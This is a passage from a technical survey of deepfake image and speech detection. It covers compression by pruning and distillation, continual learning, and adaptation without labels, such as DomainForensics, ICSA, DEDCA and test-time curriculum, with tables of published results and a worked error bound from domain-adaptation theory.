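The other six adapted a trained network to a new dataset. Two used fine-tuning, with or without quantisation, and four used pruning or distillation, with or without an added adapter. Pruning and distillation removed 60% to 90% of the parameters.

*A Comparative Analysis of Compression and Transfer Learning Techniques* (Karathanasis, Violos and Kompatsiaris, 2025), a longer article in the journal *Mathematics*, gives the exact figures. One experiment combined real photographs with Synthbuster, a collection of 9,000 images from nine generators. All nine generators appeared in both training and testing. The full network was 92.7% accurate, the four students between 91.9% and 92.9%, and the pruned networks between 90.9% and 91.9%.

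A second experiment used the human faces in ForenSynths, and all the fakes in the training data came from ProGAN. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the four sizes. WhichFaceIsReal is a set of synthetic portraits.

| Test images | Full network | Distilled to 40% | Pruned to 40% | Distilled to 20% | Pruned to 20% | Distilled to 10% | Pruned to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
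| ProGAN | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| StarGAN | 80.4 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 78.3 | 86.4 | 93.0 | 85.1 |
| WhichFaceIsReal | 57.4 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 61.2 |
| Face swaps | 49.2 | 49.4 | 50.3 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 56.4 | 49.6 |

Compression preserved accuracy on ProGAN, but neither the full network nor the compressed ones worked well on portraits or face swaps. Distillation did better than pruning on ProGAN at three of the four sizes, but on the other three test sets pruning did better at every size except the smallest. The ProGAN test has only 400 images, so one percentage point is four images.

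The smallest student was 12.6 points more accurate on StarGAN than its teacher. This may have little to do with distillation, because that student also used a different, more efficient type of convolution. Karathanasis and colleagues did not train any of the students on labels alone, so the teacher's effect is unknown. That comparison is worth making because, in a different field, *Robust Lightweight Deep Learning Models for Oral Cancer Screening* (2026) found that distillation was unstable and brought no robust gain over training the small network directly on labels.

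The transfer experiments have a similar problem. In some of them, the teacher had only learned to tell cats from dogs, which is a weak starting point for detecting fake faces. Students with 20% to 40% of the parameters still reached 89.3% to 89.8% on a new face dataset. With a teacher trained on another collection of real and fake faces, they reached 92.1% to 93.4%. A relevant teacher added only about three points, so the students probably learned mostly from the labels in the new dataset.

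Quantisation hardly changed accuracy, but it reduced the file only from 18.4 to 13.4 megabytes because it applied to just the last few layers. Low-rank factorisation replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices, whereas LoRA adds such a product to the matrix. At rank 6, factorisation cut accuracy on one face dataset from 99.0% to 53.6%.

### Compressing a large speech encoder

A network with 4.5 million parameters is small by current standards. In *Task-Aware Joint Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Audio Deepfake Detection*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) started from a speech detector with 317 million. They fine-tuned its encoder on ASVspoof 2019 LA and measured how much each part's weights changed. They then removed whole attention heads, channels and other units, giving priority to those whose weights had changed least. During pruning, they also trained the student,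 the network being pruned, to match the teacher's features at layers 5, 14 and 24.

This matching trained the student on ASVspoof 2019 and, without labels, on two ASVspoof 2021 collections and In-the-Wild. The table's third-to-last column is therefore not a test on new data. Only ASVspoof 5 and FoR, another speech collection, were not used in training or distillation. All figures are EERs in per cent.

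| Detector | Parameters (millions) | ASVspoof 2019 LA | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | FoR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 317 | 0.14 | 8.96 | 19.92 | 14.89 |
| Student, 75% removed | 79.2 | 0.22 | 8.43 | 17.75 | 10.51 |
| The same, without the extra unlabelled data | – | 0.39 | 25.84 | 27.48 | 16.61 |
| Student, 90% removed | 31.9 | 0.30 | 7.83 | 20.16 | 22.44 |

The extra data made little difference on the original dataset but a large one elsewhere. It lowered the EER on ASVspoof 5 by almost 10 points, even though none of it came from that dataset. An operator who compresses a detector should therefore distil it on varied recordings, which need no labels.

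The student with 75% removed did better than its teacher on both unseen collections. He and colleagues suggest that the full network had overfitted its training data and that pruning reduced the overfitting. The smallest student needs 6.3 times less computation than the teacher, and its EER is only 1.3 points higher on average across six test sets. But nearly all of that increase comes from FoR, one of the two unseen collections, where the student did much worse than the teacher, with an EER 7.6 points higher.

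Distillation may also make image detectors worse on unfamiliar generators. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) trained detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone and found that larger encoders generally did better on other generators. The smaller encoders were not compressed versions of the larger ones, so the results don't show how much performance distillation could preserve.

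### FReTAL: the old detector as teacher

Kim, Tariq and Woo (2021), in *FReTAL*, used distillation to add a generator without storing any of the original training data. Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network Xception on real videos and fakes from one generator, such as Face2Face. This is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from now on.
2. Copy the teacher's weights to the student.
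3. Pass ten real and ten fake videos from the new domain, such as FaceSwap, through both networks.
4. Sort the resulting features by class and by confidence, in five bands from 50–60% to 90–100%. The teacher's stored features stay the same, while the student's change as it trains.
5. Train the student on the sum of three losses: the label term, the teacher term at temperature 20, and the squared distance between the two networks' features in each band,

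$$L_{\text{stored}} = \sum_{n=1}^{5}\lVert \Phi_n^S-\Phi_n^T\rVert^2.$$

The "stored" features therefore come from the new videos, not the old ones. Matching them keeps the student's features close to the old detector's. The method assumes that different generators leave some similar traces.

Kim and colleagues focused on heavily compressed videos, which resemble those on social media. Their best result was 86.97%, for a detector adapted from Deepfakes to NeuralTextures. This is the average of 90.56% on the old generator and 83.38% on the new one. Plain fine-tuning reached 85.35%. They call the measure accuracy in the abstract but F1 in the methods section. The next table averages the published scores over all six pairs of generators.

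| Method | Old generator (%) | New generator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.6 | 65.9 |
| Output distillation | 78.6 | 68.5 |
| FReTAL | 85.7 | 71.4 |

FReTAL's advantage over plain fine-tuning on old generators comes almost entirely from one pair. After moving from FaceSwap to Face2Face, fine-tuning scored 40.9% on FaceSwap and FReTAL scored 81.8%. Across the other five pairs, fine-tuning averaged 86.1% on the old generator and FReTAL averaged 86.5%. FReTAL's benefit was more consistent on the new generator, where it scored higher than fine-tuning for every pair.

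The contribution of the stored features is harder to judge. According to the paper, the version with output distillation alone used neither the feature loss nor the label term. A student that starts as an exact copy of its teacher and is trained only to match it has nothing to learn. Yet this version scored 65.3% on FaceSwap, compared with 50.6% for the unadapted Face2Face detector, so it must have received some label information.

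### What has replaced FReTAL

Most newer methods store something from the earlier data. Kim, Tariq and Woo followed FReTAL with CoReD, which combines distillation with replay. According to *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (2025), most current methods for updating face detectors are based on replaying stored samples. Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues also used replay to add new generators.

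*Unifying Locality of KANs and Feature Drift Compensation Projection* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2025) compared several of these methods by training on FaceForensics++, DFDCP, DFD and Celeb-DF v2, in that order. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the closest of them to FReTAL, matches the old model's outputs on new data and stores no old items.

| Method | What it stores from earlier datasets | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
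|---|---|---|---|
| LwF (2017) | Nothing but the old model | 76.7 | 14.4 |
| CoReD (2021) | Training items | 81.2 | 11.4 |
| DFIL (2023) | Training items | 85.5 | 7.0 |
| SUR-LID (2025) | Training items | 91.1 | 4.4 |
| KAN-CFD (2025) | Features of training items | 91.6 | 4.1 |

These are the best published results for each method, but the methods use different encoders, so small gaps in accuracy mean little. KAN-CFD (Zhang, Peng and colleagues) stores 500 feature lists instead of images, which takes 99.5% less space and avoids keeping pictures of people. The stored features become outdated when the encoder changes, so the method also learns a function that converts old features to new ones. Its classifier uses separate local functions for each dataset, which limits interference between datasets.

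This method still uses distillation. With the label loss alone, forgetting was 31.4 points. Matching the previous encoder's features on the new data reduced it to 13.4, and adding a loss that separates old and new features reduced it to 4.1. Also keeping the original images lowered it only slightly, to 3.5. For operators who do store images, *Direct Discrepancy Replay* (2026) reports a form of replay that appears to reveal less about people's identities.

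### When a student inherits its teacher's blind spots

If a teacher takes a certain kind of fake for real, the teacher term trains the student to make the same mistake, though the labels can correct it if they have enough weight. Suppose the teacher gives a fake a score of 1 for "fake" and 4 for "real", and the temperature is 4. If the student can adjust its score for this image freely and both terms have equal weight, the terms balance when the student's probability of "fake" is 39%, so it still misses the fake at a threshold of 50%. With 80% of the weight on the label term, that probability rises to 75% and the student catches the fake. Karathanasis and colleagues likewise found that students of a poor teacher did better with more weight on the labels.

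Unlabelled data cannot correct the teacher in this way. He and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's errors limit their method, and adjusting for the teacher's confidence brought only marginal gains. Their student's better results on unseen speech show that a student need not copy every error, but the teacher term does not favour the correct answer over the teacher's.

A larger teacher may not help much. *Not Every Cue Is Evidence* (2026) examines student models that explain their verdicts on faces, and measures how far the explanations rely on cues that the image doesn't support. Replacing a teacher with a larger one from the same family lowered this measure by only 2 to 4 points, and it was still 54.1% with a 38-billion-parameter teacher. A method designed to deal with unsupported cues lowered it to 21.6% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

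Distillation can transfer a skill that the student's own data don't cover. Hinton and colleagues distilled a digit classifier into a smaller one using data with every 3 removed. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned about threes from the teacher's outputs for other digits, which showed how much each resembled a 3. A real-or-fake score contains no comparable information about a generator missing from the student's data, so a student detector needs either examples of that generator or features that respond to it.

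New data help most when they add something the teacher or the student lacks. *BreathNet* (2026) describes a speech method called FTDKD, in which a teacher trained on high-quality recordings guides a student trained on compressed ones. The teacher can detect traces that compression makes harder to find. If neither network has seen a generator's fakes, higher-quality recordings of other fakes won't necessarily help the student detect them.

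Averaging the outputs of several teachers can reduce errors if the teachers make different mistakes. In a speech-recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, the average of ten networks was 61.1% accurate on short stretches of sound, compared with 58.9% for a single network. One student trained on that average reached 60.8%. All ten networks had the same design and training data, so they could have shared errors, which the student would then have learned.

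Distillation can combine teachers with different specialities. *Joint Fullband-Subband Modeling for High-Resolution SingFake Detection* (2026) trains teachers on separate frequency bands of singing and distils them into one full-range detector. For video, *Teacher-Student Structure for Domain Adaptation in Ensemble Audio-Visual Video Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes an earlier method, CDC, with two teachers that each specialise in one type of forgery. Averaging the teachers' outputs can cancel out a specialist's correct prediction. If one teacher scores a fake video 4 for "fake" and 1 for "real", and the other scores it 1 and 4, the average probability of "fake" is 50%. CDC therefore varies the weights in its distillation loss, and labelled examples can show which teacher is more reliable for each kind of fake. Without such labels, distillation from several models has to rely on other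 signals, such as agreement between the models.

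## Adapting without labels

Unlabelled uploads show how the target data differ overall from the source data, but not which differences separate real items from fakes. Adaptation methods use assumptions in place of the missing labels, for example that the detector's most confident predictions are right, and they help only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

The choice of method also depends on whether the operator still has the source data. If so, training can bring source and target features closer together. If only trained detectors remain, adaptation has to rely on their outputs. Test-time adaptation updates a detector on the material it is checking.

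### Aligning source and target features

If target features look like source features, a classifier trained on the source is more likely to work on the target. The error bound behind this idea also depends on a condition about the labels, which alignment alone cannot guarantee.

The adversarial form of alignment adds a domain classifier $d$, which estimates from an item's features how likely it is to come from the source. It needs no real-or-fake labels, because the operator knows which collection each item belongs to. With $e$ for the encoder and $D_S$ and $D_T$ for the two domains, the loss is

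$$V(e,d) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_S}\big[\log d(e(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_T}\big[\log\big(1-d(e(x))\big)\big].$$

Training alternates between adjusting $d$ to raise $V$ and adjusting $e$ to lower it. $V$ is close to 0 when the domain classifier confidently identifies every item's origin, and about −1.39 when it gives every item a probability of 50%. The encoder and the real-or-fake classifier also minimise the ordinary loss on labelled source data, so that the features still separate real from fake there. Other methods directly match statistics of the source and target features. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations* (2026), for example, uses CORAL, which matches covariances.

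*DomainForensics* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied adversarial alignment to faces and added a second stage. The aligned detector becomes the teacher, and a copy of it, the student, learns to reproduce its probabilities on unlabelled target images while the domain classifier keeps the features aligned. After each epoch, the student's weights replace the teacher's.

They used each of the four generators in FaceForensics++ as the source and each of the other three as the target. On high-quality video, detectors trained on the source alone had an average AUC of 65.0% on the target, and adaptation raised it to 98.2%. Alignment accounted for most of the gain in one test on heavily compressed video, with Deepfakes as the source and Face2Face as the target. The AUC rose from 58.0% to 86.5% with alignment and to 92.1% with both stages.

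The gains did not always extend to other generators. Each adapted detector was also tested on the two generators that were neither its source nor its target, and its AUC rose in 15 of these 24 cases and fell in nine. For example, adapting from Deepfakes to NeuralTextures lowered the AUC on FaceSwap from 55.2% to 43.5%. Adaptation can also reduce performance on the source. Adapting from NeuralTextures to FaceSwap lowered the AUC on NeuralTextures from 95.7% to 70.1%.

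Adaptation left more errors when the target domain differed more from the source. Adapting from FaceForensics++ to Celeb-DF raised the AUC from 81.9% to 90.2%. On FFIW, which has many faces in profile, the AUC rose from 63.9% to 76.8%, but a detector trained on self-blended images reached 83.2% without target data. Detectors adapted from a single FaceForensics++ generator to StyleGAN's wholly synthetic faces reached only 55.1% to 68.6% on high-quality images.

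### When the share of fakes differs

Matching the two overall distributions can pair real target items with source fakes. Suppose half of the source items are fake but only 10 of 100 target items are, and the encoder already separates the two classes perfectly in both domains. The domain classifier can still tell the domains apart, because an item in the "fake" region is five times as likely to come from the source. To remove this difference, the encoder must move 40 of the 90 real target items into that region. The detector, which made no mistakes before alignment, then flags 44% of real target items as fake.

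More generally, if the features match exactly, the detector flags the same share of items in both domains. Let $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ be the shares of fakes in the source and the target. A detector that makes no mistakes on the source flags a share $\pi_S$ of the target, so its error rate there is at least

$$|\pi_S-\pi_T|.$$

The *DomainForensics* experiments avoided much of this problem. Source and target had the same proportions of real and fake data when each used a single FaceForensics++ generator. For Celeb-DF, Lv and colleagues balanced the data by taking 32 frames from each real training video and four from each fake one, which an operator without labels could not do.

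Aligning real items with real items and fakes with fakes would avoid pulling real items towards fakes, but it requires an estimate of which target items are fake. *Towards Open-world Generalized Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes an earlier method that groups unlabelled items into clusters, matches the clusters to known types of forgery and labels the items accordingly. If the method matches a cluster of real items to a known forgery, alignment still pulls those items towards fakes.

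### ICSA: adapting when the source data are gone

An operator may have several trained detectors but not the data used to train them. Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation, ICSA, in *Iterative Collaborative Source-free Adaptation for Unseen Face Forgery Detection*. It starts with several source models, each trained on a different generator, and a set of unlabelled images from the target.

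The first step estimates how reliable each model is on each image. One measure is agreement with the other models. If $p_k$ contains model $k$'s probabilities for "real" and "fake", and $\bar p$ is the average of the other models' probabilities, then

$$A_k = 1-\frac{\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\bar p)}{\log 2}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when two probability distributions match and $\log 2$ when they do not overlap, so $A_k$ runs from 0 to 1.

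Several models can make the same wrong prediction, so ICSA also uses each model's features. For each model, it averages the features of the images classified as real into one prototype and those of the images classified as fake into another. The second measure, $B_k$, is high when an image lies much closer to the prototype of its predicted class than to the other one. The sum $A_k+B_k$ determines how much weight a model's prediction gets. A model whose sum is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

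The second step, collaborative distillation, trains each model with two kinds of teacher:

- The other models supply a weighted average of their predictions, which the student learns to match. This term has a weight of only 0.1.
- A slowly changing copy of the student supplies the main term. The copy gets a lightly altered image, and the student must give a similar answer for a version with blur, compression or changed colours.

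Before using the copy's scores, ICSA subtracts their running average. Without this centring, the copy can drift towards giving every image the same label.

The third step repeats the process. During each round, the training targets that each model gets from the other models stay fixed. All the models switch to their new weights together at the end of the round, and ICSA then recalculates the reliability scores. After three rounds, it combines the predictions of all the adapted models.

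Huang and colleagues tested ICSA on 18 generators from DF40, six in each of three categories. For each target generator, they used five Xception networks trained on the other generators in its category. They also ran six harder tests in which four of the five source models came from other categories. The table gives average AUC in per cent. The first row shows the result of averaging the source models' predictions without adaptation, and the next seven show results for general methods of adapting several models without source data.

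| Method | Face swaps | Reenactment | Entire synthesis | All 18 targets | Mixed-category tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 89.3 | 93.9 | 74.0 | 85.7 | 76.0 |
| CAiDA | 72.5 | 85.4 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 67.6 |
| DECISION | 84.6 | 88.9 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 73.3 |
| OBBV | 80.6 | 88.3 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| DATE | 83.3 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 80.5 | 72.8 |
| EAAF | 85.8 | 90.2 | 73.8 | 83.2 | 70.5 |
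| Bi-ATEN | 83.5 | 89.8 | 74.6 | 82.6 | 72.9 |
| SEA | 77.8 | – | – | – | 69.3 |
| ICSA | 90.8 | 92.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 83.2 |

Of the six general methods with results for all 18 targets, only DECISION did better on average than the unadapted detectors. The seventh, SEA, has no overall average because it found no suitable source model for two targets. None of the seven beat the unadapted detectors in the mixed-category tests. These methods were designed for recognising objects, where the classes differ far more visibly than real and fake faces do.

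ICSA's gain came almost entirely from synthetic faces. On StyleGAN3, the AUC rose from 57.1% to 99.3%. On DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based generator, all five source models started near chance, and the combined AUC reached only 60.8%. Detection of reenactment got slightly worse on average. When Wav2Lip was the target, the model trained on SadTalker improved from 72.9% to 84.1%, but the four less suitable models lowered the combined AUC from 67.6% to 64.1%.

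The reliability scores contributed little. The average across the 18 targets was 91.8% with equal weights for all models and 91.4% with self-distillation alone. Removing the centring step lowered the average to 85.7%, which eliminated the gain.

ICSA also helped less when the starting network was better. EfficientNet-B4 had an average AUC of 91.9% before adaptation, almost as high as Xception's after adaptation, and ICSA raised it to 95.2%. The gain was 3.2 points, compared with 6.3 for Xception.

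These scores come from the same images that ICSA adapted to, so they are relevant to an operator checking a fixed archive but are weaker evidence of how well it would detect fakes in later uploads. All the real videos came from FaceForensics++, so the tests varied the generator but not the source of the real videos.

### Pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation

Test-time adaptation can treat each batch separately or carry what the detector has learned from one batch to the next. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) calls the first kind episodic and the second online. Both require the detector to generate its own training signal.

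Pseudo-labelling treats items that the detector scores above a high threshold, say 0.9, as fake and those below 0.1 as real, then continues training as if these labels were correct. A confidence threshold alone may not help much. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data from Unknown Sources via Dual-Path Guidance* (2025) added unlabelled faces to the training of two strong detectors, Forensics Adapter and Effort, at thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Forensics Adapter's average AUC on five datasets fell from 89.6% to between 88.3% and 89.4%, while Effort's rose from 87.5% to 88.8% at best.

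Entropy minimisation makes the detector's predictions more decisive without assigning labels. If $p$ is the predicted probability of "fake", the loss is

$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

It is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the score behind the probability, lowering the entropy pushes $s$ in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial s}=s\,p(1-p).$$

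This has the same sign as $s$. A fake with a probability of 0.6 moves towards 1, as it should, but a real image with the same probability also moves towards 1. In *DomainForensics*, replacing self-distillation with entropy minimisation badly degraded the detector. After adaptation from Deepfakes to Face2Face on heavily compressed video, its AUC was 74.9% on Deepfakes and 55.0% on Face2Face.

### DEDCA: using disagreement between two kinds of evidence

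*DEDCA* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a second signal to entropy minimisation. Its detector has two branches. One classifies images with a frozen CLIP encoder. The other cuts the image into small squares, shuffles them to hide its content, and looks for unusual local patterns in the pixels. A gate sets how much weight each branch gets for a given image.

If the gate gives both branches similar weight but their predictions differ, at least one is probably unreliable. DEDCA therefore penalises disagreement, most strongly when the weights are equal. Two further terms keep the gate and the confident predictions close to the original detector's.

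The detector processes 64 images at a time, taking ten training steps before it classifies them. It keeps the updated weights for the next batch. Only about 540,000 of its 98 million parameters change, including those of the gate. Adaptation adds 4.5 milliseconds per image to the 2.8 that ordinary classification takes.

Tan and colleagues tested on GenImage, which contains images from eight generators. In each run, they left one generator out of training, then gave the detector that generator's images, mixed with real ones, without labels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

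| Generator left out | Without adaptation | With DEDCA |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Wukong | 96.2 | 98.7 |
| GLIDE | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| BigGAN | 95.1 | 98.5 |
| Midjourney | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| ADM | 75.7 | 80.2 |
| VQDM | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Average | 89.4 | 92.0 |

Adaptation added 2.6 points to an already strong detector. The adapted detector led the best unadapted competitor, MoLD, by only 0.6 points; MoLD reached 91.4% in the same test. Leaving out Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 or Wukong is a weak test because the three are closely related. Images from the three hardest generators remained hard to detect after adaptation.

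Entropy minimisation alone raised accuracy on ADM from 75.7% to 76.1%, while the full method raised it to 80.2%. Average precision also rose, from 86.5% to 90.5%, so adaptation improved how the detector ranked images as well as how well its threshold fit. Three other test-time methods lowered the same detector's average accuracy from 89.4% to between 81.3% and 87.9%.

Adaptation helped more when the images had been altered by changes such as blur, resizing and JPEG compression, where it raised average accuracy from 82.8% to 88.1%.

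### Test-Time Curriculum: starting with the safest labels

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Curriculum for Open-Set AIGC Detection*, used pseudo-labels but introduced them gradually. Their method, TTC, works on a whole collection at once:

1. Classify each image at three scales, from small patches to the full picture, and average the probabilities.
2. Keep the images with a confidence of at least 90%, and select equal numbers of apparent fakes and apparent real images. If one class has more candidates than needed, take its least confident ones, which have more to teach the detector.
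3. Train on these labels, with a penalty for moving far from the original weights.
4. Repeat with thresholds of 80% and 70%. Stop and return to the previous version if the share of predicted fakes and the detector's confidence have changed in a suspicious way.

The final score combines the three scales so that strong evidence of a fake at any one of them counts heavily.

The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent on five collections. One of them, AIGCGuard, is new and contains 3,100 real images and 124,000 fakes from 40 recent generators. DDA is a detector that does not adapt. It has the same encoder and training data as the base detector, but its training also aligns real and generated images with each other.

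| Collection | Base detector | Base detector with TTC | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetect | 81.6 | 93.0 | 87.8 |
| AIGI-Holmes | 82.9 | 99.1 | 96.3 |
| GenImage | 80.1 | 92.5 | 91.7 |
| Chameleon | 62.4 | 91.1 | 82.4 |
| AIGCGuard | 60.6 | 78.4 | 77.2 |

TTC's gains over its base detector are much larger than DEDCA's, but its base detector was weaker to begin with. Better-aligned training data brought much of the same improvement without adaptation, especially on GenImage and AIGCGuard. Zhang, Gu and colleagues also achieved large gains by applying TTC to AIDE and C2P-CLIP. They did not apply it to DDA, the strongest static detector in the comparison, so it is unknown how much TTC would improve it.

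Updating the detector accounts for only part of the improvement. On AIGI-Holmes, balanced pseudo-labels at a single scale raised accuracy from 82.9% to 92.9%. Adding images with less confident labels, with no other change, lowered it to 83.8% because more of those labels were wrong. Averaging across scales made the labels more reliable and raised accuracy to 97.0%, and the final method of combining scores raised it to 99.1%. There is no result for the base detector using several scales without adaptation, which would separate the two effects.

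TTC generalises to images it did not adapt to. Zhang, Gu and colleagues adapted the base detector on 10,000 of the 152,598 images in AIGCDetect and tested it on the rest. It reached 94.4%, almost the same as with the full collection. Adapting on the 10,000 images took 0.8 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 11.2 hours for the full collection.

### Confident mistakes, rare fakes and drift

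If a detector is confidently wrong about a new generator, pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation both reinforce the error. Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting the base detector on AIGCDetect for one round with labels of controlled accuracy. Balanced accuracy was 95.1% with 90% of the labels correct, 89.9% with 85% correct and 79.3% with 80% correct, the last of these lower than the 81.6% without adaptation. TTC's own pseudo-labels were about 92% correct in that collection, only about 12 points above the level at which adaptation did harm. TENT, a standard method based on entropy minimisation, ended at 50.0%, no better than guessing.

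DEDCA's second signal can correct a mistake that only one branch makes. If both branches mistake a fake for a real image, they agree, so the loss doesn't reveal the error. ICSA has a similar weakness when most of its source models are wrong. Measuring reliability only by agreement between models gave slightly worse results than weighting the models equally.

Pseudo-labels are more likely to be wrong when a stream contains few fakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are fake. The detector confidently recognises 60 of them, but also confidently labels 198 of the 9,900 real items (2%) as fake. Only 60 of its 258 "fake" pseudo-labels are then correct. TTC would add 258 apparent real items to balance the classes. Even if all of those were correct, only about 62% of all the pseudo-labels would be, far below the level at which adaptation did harm in the controlled test. Small batches are a further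 problem because, with 1% fakes, just over half of all batches of 64 would contain no fake at all.

None of the three recent studies tested adaptation with so few fakes. AIGCGuard is unbalanced in the opposite direction, since only 2.4% of its images are real. TTC skips a round if it finds no reliable examples of one class, but it would not skip in the example above, where both classes have plenty of confident examples. Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that extreme imbalance may prevent useful adaptation.

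Each updated detector produces the training signal for the next update, so small errors can build up and cause drift. The studies tested this only in part. Huang and colleagues ran ICSA for ten rounds, and its average AUC rose from 91.4% after the first to 92.6%, but the target images stayed the same throughout. Tan and colleagues updated DEDCA from batch to batch, with fakes from only one generator in each stream. On ADM, removing the terms that tie DEDCA to the original detector lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 77.9%. They did not test random orders of images or the stricter procedure of classifying each batch before learning from it. TTC adapts to one fixed collection and was not tested on a stream.

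No study followed a detector through a succession of new generators, as an operator would have to over several months. An operator who keeps the original weights can undo a bad update, but only after noticing it. TTC's safety check uses only the detector's own predictions, and a confident mistake can look much like a successful adaptation. Testing the detector on a small labelled sample of old and new material, kept out of the updates, would distinguish the two.

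## Why a gain on one generator does not carry over to the next

Fine-tuning, distillation and adaptation without labels need different data, but all of them fit the detector to the data it gets. The adapted detector works on the next generator only if that generator leaves traces the detector has learned to use, and none of these methods ensures this.

### A detector with two features

Suppose a detector measures only two features of an image. The first, $u$, is 1 if the image has a mark that generator A leaves, and the second, $v$, is 1 if it has a mark that generator B leaves. Otherwise they are 0. Real images have neither mark. The detector computes the probability of "fake" as

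$$p = \sigma(w_u u + w_v v + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. For an item with label $y$ (1 for fake, 0 for real), a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the two weights by

$$\Delta w_u = \eta\,(y-p)\,u, \qquad \Delta w_v = \eta\,(y-p)\,v.$$

When the training data consist of real images and fakes from A, $v$ is always 0, so $w_v$ never changes. The weight $w_u$ grows until the detector separates the two classes perfectly. If $w_v$ started at 0, fakes from B get the same score as real images, and the AUC on B is 0.5. If $w_v$ started slightly below 0, every fake from B scores lower than every real image, and the AUC is 0. Real features are noisier than this, but initial weights that training leaves unchanged are one way a detector can score below chance on a new generator.

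Fine-tuning on labelled fakes from B raises $w_v$, so the detector catches fakes from both generators. It would still classify fakes from a third generator with its own mark as real. Distillation passes on the weights the teacher already has, which is consistent with the results for the compressed networks that kept their accuracy on ProGAN but stayed near chance on face swaps. Training on B's fakes wrongly pseudo-labelled as real pushes $w_v$ below 0.

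Detectors can learn shortcuts, which are cues that work on the training data but not beyond them, even when a better cue is available. Suppose every generator also leaves a faint common trace $z$, which is 0.2 in all fakes and 0 in real images. If all weights start at 0 and all the training fakes come from A, the common trace accounts for only about 4% of the gap between the scores of fakes and real images. The rest comes from A's own mark, which a new generator's fakes lack, and a little noise could hide the small gap that remains. With equal numbers of fakes from ten generators, each with its own mark, the common trace accounts for about 29%, because all the fakes strengthen its weight while only a tenth of them strengthen the weight on each mark.

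Variety in the training data helps in practice. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier collection of images from 4,803 generators, which showed that detectors generalise better as the number and diversity of generators grow. But adding more varied data does not always help. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a detector for several kinds of fake image, whose training data included 2.3 million face images. Adding about 14 million more from ScaleDF, which covers over 100 forgery methods, lowered the detector's relative AUC on deepfakes by 4.9%.

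### "Fake" is an open class

No training set can represent every kind of fake, because "fake" covers anything that isn't a genuine recording from a camera or microphone, including the output of systems that nobody has built yet. Each new generator can leave traces that no earlier one left, and lack traces that earlier ones had in common. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) says that detectors that look for a particular fingerprint or inconsistency become unreliable because not all generators produce it.

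A detector's accuracy can fall sharply on generators that are not closely related to the one it was trained on. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (Shuai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its accuracy was 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.2% on the closely related Wukong, but 53.5% on ADM, another diffusion model, and 52.0% on BigGAN.

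*DetectZoo* (2026) compares detectors trained on different families of generators. On images from nine GANs, the GAN-trained detector NPR averaged 94.8% accuracy, while DRCT, trained on diffusion images, averaged 50.3%. These are different detectors, so their training data may not explain the whole gap.

Real images differ between datasets too. *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection via Real Distribution Bias Correction* (2026) treats the real images in any dataset as a biased sample of all real images, so a detector can make errors on a new dataset even if the fakes come from a generator seen in training.

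### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when it moves from one domain to another. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target items that classifier $h$ gets wrong. With unlimited data,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_S,D_T) + \lambda.$$

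The second term measures how differently the two domains look to the classifiers that training can choose from. Take any two of them, $h$ and $h'$, and compare how often they disagree in each domain. Half the divergence is the largest difference that any pair can produce:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_S,D_T) = \max_{h,h'}\big|P_S(h\neq h') - P_T(h\neq h')\big|.$$

The last term belongs to the best joint classifier, $h^*$, the one with the lowest total error on the two domains:

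$$\lambda = \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h^*).$$

Suppose a detector gets 2% of source items wrong, half the divergence is 0.30, and the best joint classifier gets 2% wrong on the source and 3% on the target, so that $\lambda = 0.05$. The limit is then

$$0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37.$$

The proof bounds how often the detector and the best joint classifier disagree. Each is wrong on 2% of source items, so they disagree on at most 4% of them. The disagreement rate can be at most 30 percentage points higher on the target, so they disagree on at most 34% of target items. Where they agree, the detector is wrong only if the joint classifier is too, which happens on at most 3% of target items. The detector's target error is therefore at most 37%.

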